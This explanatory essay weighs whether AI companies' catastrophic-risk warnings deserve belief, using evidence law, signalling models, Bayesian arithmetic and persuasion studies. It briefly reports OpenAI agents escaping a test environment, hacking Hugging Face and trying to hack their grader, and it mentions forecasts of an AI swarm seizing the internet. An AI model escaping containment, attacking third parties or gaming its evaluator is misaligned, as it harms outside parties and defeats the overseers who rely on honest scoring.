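# AI company risk warnings as statements against interest or as regulatory moat-building

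## The warnings and the two ways of reading them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their leaders and staff warn of catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that the technology causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable damage. Some people treat these warnings as evidence of danger, reasoning that a company has little to gain by calling its own product deadly. Others think the companies gain a good deal, either because the warnings advertise how powerful the product is or because they invite rules that favor the leading firms.

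### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Five days later the thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

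On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, backed it within hours. Altman promised to copy one of Amodei's commitments, and Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

On 14 September, President Trump responded by posting that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of a slower AI build-out, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman still took the subject to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September.

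Four days later, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a report that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The reporter pointed to the November midterm elections, the stock-market listings both companies were preparing, and the chance to set their own safety rules while no law did so. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

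### Against interest, hype and moat

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker's own interests, and listeners tend to find it more credible for that reason. On the against-interest reading, AI risk warnings are credible because they harm the interests of the people who give them. An executive who cared only about selling AI would call the product useful and safe. A warning of mass death gives customers a reason to hesitate, lawmakers a reason to step in, and future plaintiffs a damaging quotation. If executives issue the warning anyway, the simplest explanation is that they believe it, and they see new models before anyone outside does.

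The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), calls the rival explanations "clearly false". He writes that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as a scheme for making money, that researchers outside the companies share the worry, and that the leaders voiced it before they had companies to promote. Musk made a shorter version of the argument on a podcast quoted in Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), saying of the many people at Anthropic and OpenAI who call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Musk competes with both firms and risks little by calling their models dangerous, so his argument rests entirely on what those insiders say.

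On the hype reading, the warnings help AI companies rather than hurt them, because they promote the product by implying that it is extremely powerful. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that AI companies are spending enormous sums on a speculative business model, which will succeed only if people let AI into nearly every part of their working and private lives. People will do that only for a technology they think is extraordinary, and few things sound more extraordinary than a machine that could end civilization. A machine that powerful could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

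Coxon had written that his thread was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that the risk can be real and the sales effect can be real too, "intentional or not". This reading is hard to rebut because evidence that a speaker is sincere doesn't count against it. It is also weaker than it first appears, because the sales effect can happen without anyone intending it and so is no sign that the warning is false.

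Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, holds a harsher version. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) argues that the warnings make the products look far more capable than they are and draw regulators away from the harms AI does now toward scenarios that will never happen. Unlike Serazio's version, Marx's leaves no room for the danger to be real, and events have made it the harder of the two to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident far short of extinction but more serious than a story about chatbots waking up.

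On the moat reading, companies issue the warnings to bring about rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. In the strongest version of the argument, safety rules also cost the large companies money, but a company with billions in revenue can absorb the expense of paperwork, testing and lawyers, while a startup may not be able to. The warning creates demand for the rule, and the company that gave the warning gets a say when officials write it. This can work even if the company is honest and the danger is real.

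The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X, and Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A few weeks earlier California had enacted Senate Bill 53, which imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

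Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law only because Congress had not acted. He also argued that simple rules with a threshold (a level of computation, spending or revenue below which they do not apply) would protect startups and could help "the entire ecosystem". The second argument matters more because outsiders can read a bill to see which firms it covers, but they cannot inspect the motive Sacks accused Anthropic of having.

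Sacks widened the charge in September 2026. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the threat from open-source AI. The open-source part is a version of the moat reading. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, undercut companies that charge for access. Trump and Sacks agree that somebody manufactured the alarm, but they disagree about whom it serves. Trump assumes in his question about bankruptcy that strong regulation would ruin the companies that ask for it, while Sacks assumes that it would help them.

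The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist by profession. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump on a live call that there was too much alarm about AI, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

A warning can be both sincere and profitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine ("I believe *he believes* the things he is saying") but also thinks that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei openly describes both aims, writing that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. So Amodei could be honest despite the profit motive, and his proposed rules could still be bad.

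Honest people can also be wrong. Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), defends Coxon against attacks on his character. Coxon worked at both companies, so he can say what people there think, but Marcus argues that parts of the question of whether AI will kill everyone within five years lie outside Coxon's expertise. This seems right, though insiders' beliefs are some evidence about the danger itself, to the extent that they rest on things insiders have seen in the models and outsiders have not.

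### Four claims in one essay

The two camps are often arguing about different claims, because a single speech can make four: that the technology is powerful, that it is dangerous, that the speaker's company can be trusted to build it, and that a particular rule is needed. Amodei makes all four in his September essay, and each affects his interests differently.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Left unchecked, he writes, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their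 performance. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His remedy is "pacing", which he distinguishes from a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous systems behave. An extra year or two now, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

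1. Each frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic commits to this alone and calls on governments to require it of the other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
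3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The claim that AI is powerful suits Anthropic almost however Amodei phrases it. The essay opens by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and the scenario of an AI swarm seizing the internet is also a forecast of remarkable capability. The hype reading fits best here, because a company's claims about the strength of its own product deserve the usual skepticism.

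The claim of danger is only partly against Amodei's interest. It invites regulation and may frighten customers, but the essay's main example is a competitor's failure. Amodei also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and that no company should dismiss the attack as OpenAI's problem. Those statements go against his interest more than the botnet forecast does. The kind of danger matters too. A warning about a swarm that could seize the internet makes the technology sound impressive, but it is hard to see a sales pitch in a warning about an agent that tries to hack its own grader, because that sounds like a product that cheats.

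On the question of trust, the essay contains no statements against interest. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". This is a reassurance, meaning a statement that a risk is small, that a model is safe or that the company has the danger under control. Readers may be tempted to give it the credit he earns by admitting danger. Four days earlier, Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, had said that there was no plan yet.

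The proposed rules have to be judged separately. Embedded evaluators are a burden on Anthropic because outsiders would see how it trains its models and could report what went wrong. But once Anthropic has accepted that burden, a law that imposes it on competitors only helps Anthropic. Karpf doubts that the arrangement would be effective anyway. Bank supervisors, which Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires them. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would end up applying to work there. Legum calls the remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is restraining its own development.

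The joint speed limit in the second step would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, but Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a leader loses less than its pursuers when everyone slows together. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, this part of the proposal is not a statement against interest. Altman, by contrast, called pacing "well worth this cost". Global coordination depends on governments and may never happen, so an executive gives up almost nothing by recommending it.

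### Whose interest

Talk of "the speaker's interest" also conflates the interests of several parties. As a company, Anthropic needs capital, customers and tolerable relations with governments. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and it puts its total addressable market at $30 trillion, by Karpf's account. A founder profits when the company does, but may be willing to give up some of its money to protect a reputation or advance a cause. Amodei's warnings hurt both him and the company by drawing personal attacks from a president whose administration had already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models.

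Employees have less say than executives over what their company does, but their salaries and equity tie them to it. Resigning loosens that tie. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. That makes his thread a much better candidate for a statement against interest than anything a serving chief executive has published. But the thread may still have helped his former employer. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic and OpenAI saw it as an opening to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market just when they needed fresh capital.

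Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agree that AI is powerful and dangerous. They disagree on trust, since Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. They also disagree on the remedy, since Coxon called for a pause and Amodei's plan lets every company keep training.

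## When a statement against interest deserves belief

One reason to believe Coxon is that speaking out cost him money. American judges have had to turn that intuition into a rule, because they decide whether a jury may hear a statement made outside court when the speaker is not there to answer questions.

### The rule in court

Hearsay is a statement that someone makes outside the trial and that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. Federal courts generally exclude it, because the speaker took no oath and the other side cannot cross-examine them. Rule 804(b)(3) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker is unavailable (dead, for example, or refusing to testify), a court may admit a statement that a reasonable person in the same position would have made "only if the person believed it to be true".

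To qualify, the statement must have run strongly against the speaker's property or finances, badly weakened a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to civil or criminal liability. Embarrassment doesn't count, so a judge who applied the rule to Amodei would ignore the president's attacks on him and ask about lost contracts and lawsuits. The judge would also look at how things stood when Amodei spoke. A statement that looked ruinous then would still qualify even if it later proved profitable.

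Warnings from a serving executive carry some legal risk. Under a separate rule, 801(d)(2), a statement by a company's employee about a matter within their job is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against the company. Someone suing Anthropic could therefore use Amodei's warnings as evidence without showing that they were against anyone's interest.

The standard is higher in criminal cases, where harm to the speaker is not enough to get even a confession admitted. A statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. The worry is that a friend of the accused might confess falsely and then disappear. Most courts used to weigh independent evidence, but some looked only at the circumstances of the statement, such as its timing and the speaker's likely motives. Since a 2024 amendment, all judges must also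 weigh outside evidence for and against the statement, such as evidence that the person who confessed was near the scene of the crime, according to the committee note in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*.

People usually surround a damaging statement with explanations, excuses and accusations, and courts have had to decide whether the credibility of the damaging part extends to the rest. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk of his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to a man named Williamson and that he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster that night. When the agent began arranging a delivery to catch whoever came for them, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He then said that Williamson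 had been driving ahead of him in another car and had probably seen the police search the trunk. Harris later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even with immunity and under a court order. The judge let the agent tell the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

All nine justices agreed to set aside the appeals court's judgment upholding that conviction. Writing for the Court, Justice O'Connor held that judges must consider each remark in a confession separately and admit only those that damage the speaker. Damaging remarks are more reliable, but they don't make the remarks around them more reliable. She noted that an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth", especially truth that makes the liar look bad. Harris had done roughly this, since the parts of his first story that did not incriminate him turned out to be false. In O'Connor's view, his admission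 that he knew about the cocaine qualified because it gave up his only possible defense. His remarks about Williamson did him little harm and may have helped him, as minor figures in a conspiracy often get shorter sentences for helping to convict the leaders.

The other justices disagreed on how much to admit. Justice Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, would have excluded everything. The police had caught Harris with the drugs, so denying it would have done him little good and admitting it did him almost no harm. Justice Kennedy, joined by two, would have allowed neutral remarks that accompany a damaging one, such as the name of an accomplice, but excluded self-serving ones. He would also have excluded the entire statement if the speaker had a strong motive to win favorable treatment, for instance after an offer of leniency.

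Ginsburg's point that people sacrifice little by conceding what everybody already knows is probably the most useful one outside a courtroom. It applies to an executive who concedes a danger that newspapers have already reported. O'Connor's method also suits essays like Amodei's, which put an admission of danger next to a claim to be trustworthy.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists ask more generally when anyone should believe a better-informed person who has reasons to mislead. The simplest case is cheap talk, a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The receiver acts on what the sender says, and the action affects both of them. In this model, the sender will not report the exact truth unless the two want the same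 thing. At best, the sender reports a range that the truth falls in.

Suppose the danger from some technology is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver wants precautions that match the danger, while the sender wants them 0.1 higher. Exact figures are useless, since the sender would add 0.1, the receiver would subtract it, and the sender would then add more. But the sender can honestly report whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with precautions of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A sender who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. If the danger is lower, the sender prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the sender prefers 0.65, so there is no reason to lie in either case. As the sender's bias grows, the message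 becomes less informative, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the sender cannot convey anything.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests overlap. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that a speaker can convey the whole truth if both sides want exactly the same thing, and none of it if their interests are directly opposed. An AI executive presumably wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe as much as anyone else does, so even a warning that requires no sacrifice carries some information about the danger. It carries much less about which law Congress should pass, because the executive's interests and the public's may differ widely on that question.

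A costly signal is an act or statement that would cost a false speaker more than a truthful one, so it helps tell them apart. The standard account is Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see which applicants are productive, but they can see how much schooling each has had, and schooling is harder for less productive people. In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the more productive worker will spend 0.75 on schooling to earn an extra 1. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn the same extra 1, so will not get the schooling. Employers can then tell the two apart even if nobody learned anything at school.

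Schooling works as a signal to employers because it costs some people more than others. If it cost everyone the same low amount, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing. People who argue that AI warnings must be honest because they are expensive often overlook this. A warning presumably scares off about the same number of customers whether or not the speaker is sincere. But a sincere speaker wants people to act on the warning and may think that worth the lost business, while an insincere one just loses the customers. The warning therefore has a higher net cost for the insincere speaker, which makes it a costly signal. That stops being true if the insincere speaker benefits from the warning in some other way, as the hype and moat readings propose.

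Most real statements fall between proof and cheap talk, where lying has no consequences for the speaker. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where people can lie but lose something by doing so. In his model, senders typically exaggerate, and how much a listener can learn depends on how much the sender would lose by lying. A remark on a podcast is close to cheap talk, while a false statement in a share prospectus can bring a lawsuit.

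### How far a warning should move a listener

The likelihood ratio puts a number on all this. It is how many times more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the warning if risk is high) ÷ (chance of the warning if risk is low)

To use the ratio, a listener converts their starting belief into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that catastrophic risk from AI is high starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A warning with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds to 1, or a 50% chance. A warning with a ratio of 1 would not change the listener's belief, however alarming it sounded.

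Now take two speakers, with invented percentages. Speaker A loses by warning, and so usually keeps quiet. A warns 30% of the time if risk is high and 2% of the time if it is low. The ratio is 15, the odds go from 0.25 to 3.75, and the listener's 20% becomes about 79%. Speaker B gains by warning, and warns 95% of the time if risk is high and 80% of the time if it is low. The ratio is about 1.2, and the 20% becomes about 23%. The two speakers may use exactly the same words. (A reassurance would reverse the roles, since it is the convenient thing for A to say and the inconvenient thing for B.)

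A's warning is so strong mainly because A raises false alarms only 2% of the time, and the 30% matters less. This makes the result fragile. If A raised false alarms 6% of the time, the ratio would fall from 15 to 5 and the listener would end up at 56%. Nobody can estimate an AI executive's false-alarm rate to within a few percentage points, so a ratio of 15 for such a person's warning should be treated as rough.

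The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision maker should sometimes prefer advice that leans toward what they already favor. Suppose the 20% is a minister's estimate that a project is dangerous, and the minister will cancel it only if the estimate passes 50%. A neutral adviser objects to 70% of dangerous projects and 30% of safe ones, so an objection is 2.3 times as likely when the project is dangerous. It raises the estimate to 37%. The minister goes ahead whatever this adviser says, so the advice is useless. Another adviser loves projects of this kind and objects to only 30% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones, the same rates as speaker A. An objection from this adviser raises the estimate to 79%, and the minister cancels the project.

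Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. But the biased adviser gives no warning about most of the dangerous projects (70% of them, in the example), so a leader who relied on this adviser alone would often get into trouble.

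Calvert's argument depends on the listener knowing which way the adviser leans, and people disagree about which way AI companies lean. On the against-interest reading, executives have reason to play down risk, while on the hype and moat readings they have reason to play it up. A listener who can't tell which reading is right has to give their warnings an intermediate weight.

| Who is speaking | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
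|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| A neutral speaker | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 37% |
| B, who gains by warning | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Probably A, with a 10% chance of B | 36.5% | 9.8% | 3.7 | 48% |
| Equally likely to be A or B | 62.5% | 41% | 1.5 | 28% |

A 10% suspicion that the speaker is B cuts the ratio from 15 to about 3.7. At 50% the ratio is about 1.5, and the warning has hardly any effect. The ratio falls steeply because B raises false alarms 40 times as often as A does, so B accounts for more than 80% of the false alarms even when only a tenth of speakers are B. A warning should also make the listener more suspicious of the speaker. In the 10% case, the chance that the speaker is B rises to about 55% after the warning, because B warns so much more often.

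A good deal of the disagreement over AI warnings comes from different estimates of how likely it is that warning benefits the speaker. Two people can agree on how honest and well informed executives are likely to be if warning hurts them, and still react very differently to the same speech, because one sees a 10% chance that warning benefits the executives and the other sees a 50% chance. Neither is being unreasonable. Evidence about the speaker's incentives can therefore be more informative than another warning.

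More speakers help if they are independent. In the 10% case, a second warning from an unconnected speaker whom the listener suspects to the same degree would raise the listener's estimate from 48% to about 78%. Executives at rival AI companies are not very independent. They face similar incentives, so if warning benefits one it probably benefits the others, and many of them formed their views in the same circles. An open letter with hundreds of signatures from the industry is therefore stronger evidence than one signature, but far less than hundreds of times stronger.

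### Experiments on persuasion

Psychologists have tested how people actually respond when speakers argue against their own interest. In an early experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an argument from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power the authorities should have over criminals. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, reports that the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but had little effect when he argued for weaker enforcement, which would have benefited him.

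Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked further into why this happens. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description to keep readers neutral at the start. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favor of the environment. Some participants learned that he had previously been affiliated with industrial interests, and others with environmental ones. Some learned that his audience was company workers, and others that it was environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

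The lawyer was less persuasive when his speech was what participants would have predicted, but the reason depended on what made it predictable. When his background made it predictable, participants thought he was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When his audience made it predictable, participants thought he was insincere and telling the crowd what it wanted to hear, which they called a reporting bias.

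This distinction is useful for AI warnings. People who read the warnings as hype or moat-building mostly accuse executives of reporting bias. But someone could believe that an AI researcher is sincere and still suspect a knowledge bias. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they were already worried about the technology, so we would expect them to warn about it even when doing so is strongly against their interest. The participants in the pollution experiment would probably have thought such a researcher honest but still discounted the warning, with some justification.

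Wood then tested whether the effect holds when speakers take a position that the listener dislikes, or take it to an extreme. The 288 participants, all female undergraduates, read two interviews with a student called Jim H. The first presented Jim as a strong supporter or a strong opponent of unlimited free speech, or, for a control group, did not reveal his views on it. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side opposed to the reader's, either mildly or firmly. When his position conflicted with his views on free speech, readers rated him less biased and more objective, and attributed his position more to factual evidence.

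The thesis presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the evidence that Jim changed anyone's mind is weak. The difference in opinion change between the groups was not significant by the usual standard, since a gap that size would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time if there were no real effect. According to one sentence in the results, readers changed their opinions more when Jim was predictable, which is the reverse of what Wood concludes in the discussion. The study does support the claim that people see a speaker who takes an unexpected position as less biased. How much this persuades them is less certain, and Wood notes that earlier experiments did not always find a persuasive effect either.

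Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. Wood suggests that once they had decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to think about his arguments. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken, on subjects that mattered more to the participants, found the opposite, so this may happen only when people don't care much about the topic. If it does happen with AI, a dramatic confession from an insider could lead some listeners not to check an argument they ought to check.

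These experiments don't measure very well what speakers lose by taking a position. Jim lost nothing by giving his opinions, and a free-speech supporter who wants to ban pornography may surprise people but doesn't lose his job. The criminal in the 1966 study had the clearest personal stake. The researchers also told participants what to expect from each speaker, whereas people listening to an AI executive have to work that out for themselves. Someone who has heard for years that warnings of doom are a sales pitch will find another one predictable and, if they behave like the participants in these studies, will discount it.

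### Sincerity, competence and hidden gains

In *Williamson*, O'Connor listed what can go wrong with a statement made outside court. The speaker may be lying, may have misperceived or misremembered events, or may have been misunderstood. When a statement goes against the speaker's interest, that is mainly a reason to think the speaker isn't lying. It supports the truth of the statement only to the extent that the speaker is competent to judge.

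The earlier example left this out by assuming that speaker A knows the true level of risk. Suppose instead that A has to estimate it, and believes risk is high 80% of the time when it is high and 30% of the time when it is low. As before, A warns in 30% of the cases where A believes risk is high and in 2% of the cases where A believes it is low. The chance of a warning is now 24.4% if risk is high (0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × 2%) and 10.4% if it is low. The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to about 2.3, so a warning raises the listener's probability that risk is high to 37% instead of 79%.

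Making the warning more expensive hardly helps. Even if A never warned without believing in the danger, the ratio could not exceed 80/30, or about 2.7, which would raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to 40%. A researcher who gives up millions of dollars to issue a warning has shown that they mean it. After that, only their track record, access to evidence and quality of reasoning can persuade the listener further.

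Insiders are more competent to speak about some things than others. Harris knew whether he had been aware of the cocaine. Someone who works at an AI company can know in the same way that an agent attacked its grader, that management cut a safety test short, or that no plan exists for controlling the next model. A forecast that AI will probably kill everyone is different, as Gary Marcus argued about Coxon, because much of it rests on a long chain of reasoning on which insiders have no special authority. Their forecasts deserve some extra weight, but much less than their reports of what they have witnessed.

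Listeners could turn to outside researchers, who have less at stake but also know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an adviser who shares the leader's aims, one who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do better to drop the friendly adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, it outweighs the better information, and the leader should drop the informed adviser instead. This fits AI fairly well, and it supports giving outside researchers the companies' information so that nobody has to choose between better-informed and less biased advice.

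The speaker also has to know what harm the statement will do. If an engineer posts a gloomy joke and it unexpectedly becomes a news story, the damage to the company is no evidence of sincerity, because the engineer never agreed to accept it. An unguarded remark can still be credible, but that is because someone who isn't thinking about consequences probably isn't scheming. An executive who writes a long essay with the help of a communications team has thought about the consequences and chosen to accept whatever harm the essay does.

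Finally, the speaker must not have a larger gain that the listener can't see. This is the condition that apparent confessions most often fail. Kennedy noted in *Williamson* that a person may confess to get lenient treatment, or simply to clear their conscience. Defense lawyers can use a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder", in which they bring up the worst evidence against their own client before the prosecutor can, as Purdue psychologist Kipling Williams explained in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). To a juror who doesn't know the tactic, this looks like candor against interest, but the lawyer does it to help the client.

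Whether a statement is against interest depends on what the speaker expects to gain or lose by making it. If an executive wrongly believes that a frightening speech will raise the company's valuation, the speech is not against interest, even if the share price then falls. Nor is a statement against interest if the speaker expects only a small gain, as long as it exceeds the expected loss. An executive who expects a warning to put off a few cautious customers but bring in another round of investment is not speaking against interest, though the warning may sound like a confession.

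## How a warning could raise a company's value or divert attention

Whether a frightening speech brings a company more money than it drives away is partly a question of fact. The hype reading needs four things to happen:

1. A company, or someone who works there, says that its AI is dangerous.
2. Listeners conclude that the AI must be powerful.
3. Investors, customers or recruits therefore value the company more.
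4. The company gains more from this than it loses to nervous customers, new rules and lawsuits.

People can reasonably infer that a dangerous model is powerful, since a weak one could hardly take over the internet. But a company that wants to look powerful can boast instead, as Amodei does when he predicts cures for most major diseases. A warning is better advertising than a boast only if people discount boasts and believe that admitting danger goes against the company's interest. So warnings work best as advertising on people who see them as statements against interest. An investor who thinks a warning is marketing learns nothing from it about the model.

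A warning can greatly raise a company's value in the eyes of an investor it persuades. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor sees a 10% chance that an AI company will come to be worth $5 trillion and otherwise values it at $500 billion, which averages to $950 billion. A warning that raises the 10% to 12% adds $90 billion. The same warning may also raise the chance of a law that would halve the company's value, but that chance would have to rise by about 17 percentage points to cancel the gain. If the warning raised the 10% only to 10.2%, it would add $9 billion, and a rise of about 2 points would cancel it. The hype reading is therefore more plausible for the early warnings, when investors knew little about AI and a warning could change their estimates more, than for those of late 2026, when they could look at what the models had done and what customers were paying.

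### From criti-hype to Serazio

Critics accused Musk of warning about AI for profit well before ChatGPT. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, describe writers who thought he raised the alarm to win a technological race or increase sales. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first such accusation. The donation is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it can't settle whether the warnings also increased sales.

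In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel called a related problem criti-hype. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains this as criticism of a technology that both needs and feeds the hype around it. The paper's example is Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper counts such software among the kinds of AI that cannot do what their sellers claim, so Merkley's criticism repeated the sales pitch. It might have led to a ban on police use at protests, while employers who had heard a senator vouch for the software might have kept using it to screen job applicants.

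Vinsel mostly targets critics rather than companies. In 2024 he complained that academics denounce the harms of technology and then study the latest hyped invention instead of tools already in wide use, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Others applied the idea to the industry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by making their products look sophisticated, attracting investment, shaping rules in their favor and helping them avoid questions about copyright and surveillance. Academics and campaigners who repeat the warnings may be unintentionally promoting corporate interests.

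In October 2026 Serazio extended the argument to people who work inside the companies and may be describing a real danger. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a pause on training more powerful models. That sequence fits the hype reading, but it also fits a simpler account in which ChatGPT both excited and worried people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues prefer the simpler account in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused any of the growth. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so they are not neutral, but the burden of proof is on those who claim that such talk caused the growth.

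Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that their main themes were empowerment for entrepreneurs and efficiency. The commercials he describes show people using AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If warnings of doom helped sell AI to the public, companies would presumably put more of them in their advertisements.

Anthropic came close to advertising through fear in a July 2026 commercial. It opened with a burning house and went on to show facial recognition, a homeless man and rows of gravestones, while voices asked whether anyone could trust AI and who would hit the brakes. Sam Altman, who runs the competing company OpenAI, wrote that he had taken it for satire. Other viewers objected to what looked like a shot of Arlington National Cemetery, as Сизов (2026) reported in the Ukrainian-language article *Найновіша реклама Anthropic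 лякає людей* ("Anthropic's latest ad frightens people"). A competitor's comment and a few hostile posts don't measure the ad's effect on sales. The commercial also presented Anthropic as a company that takes the dangers seriously, so it promoted trust in the company more than the power of its AI.

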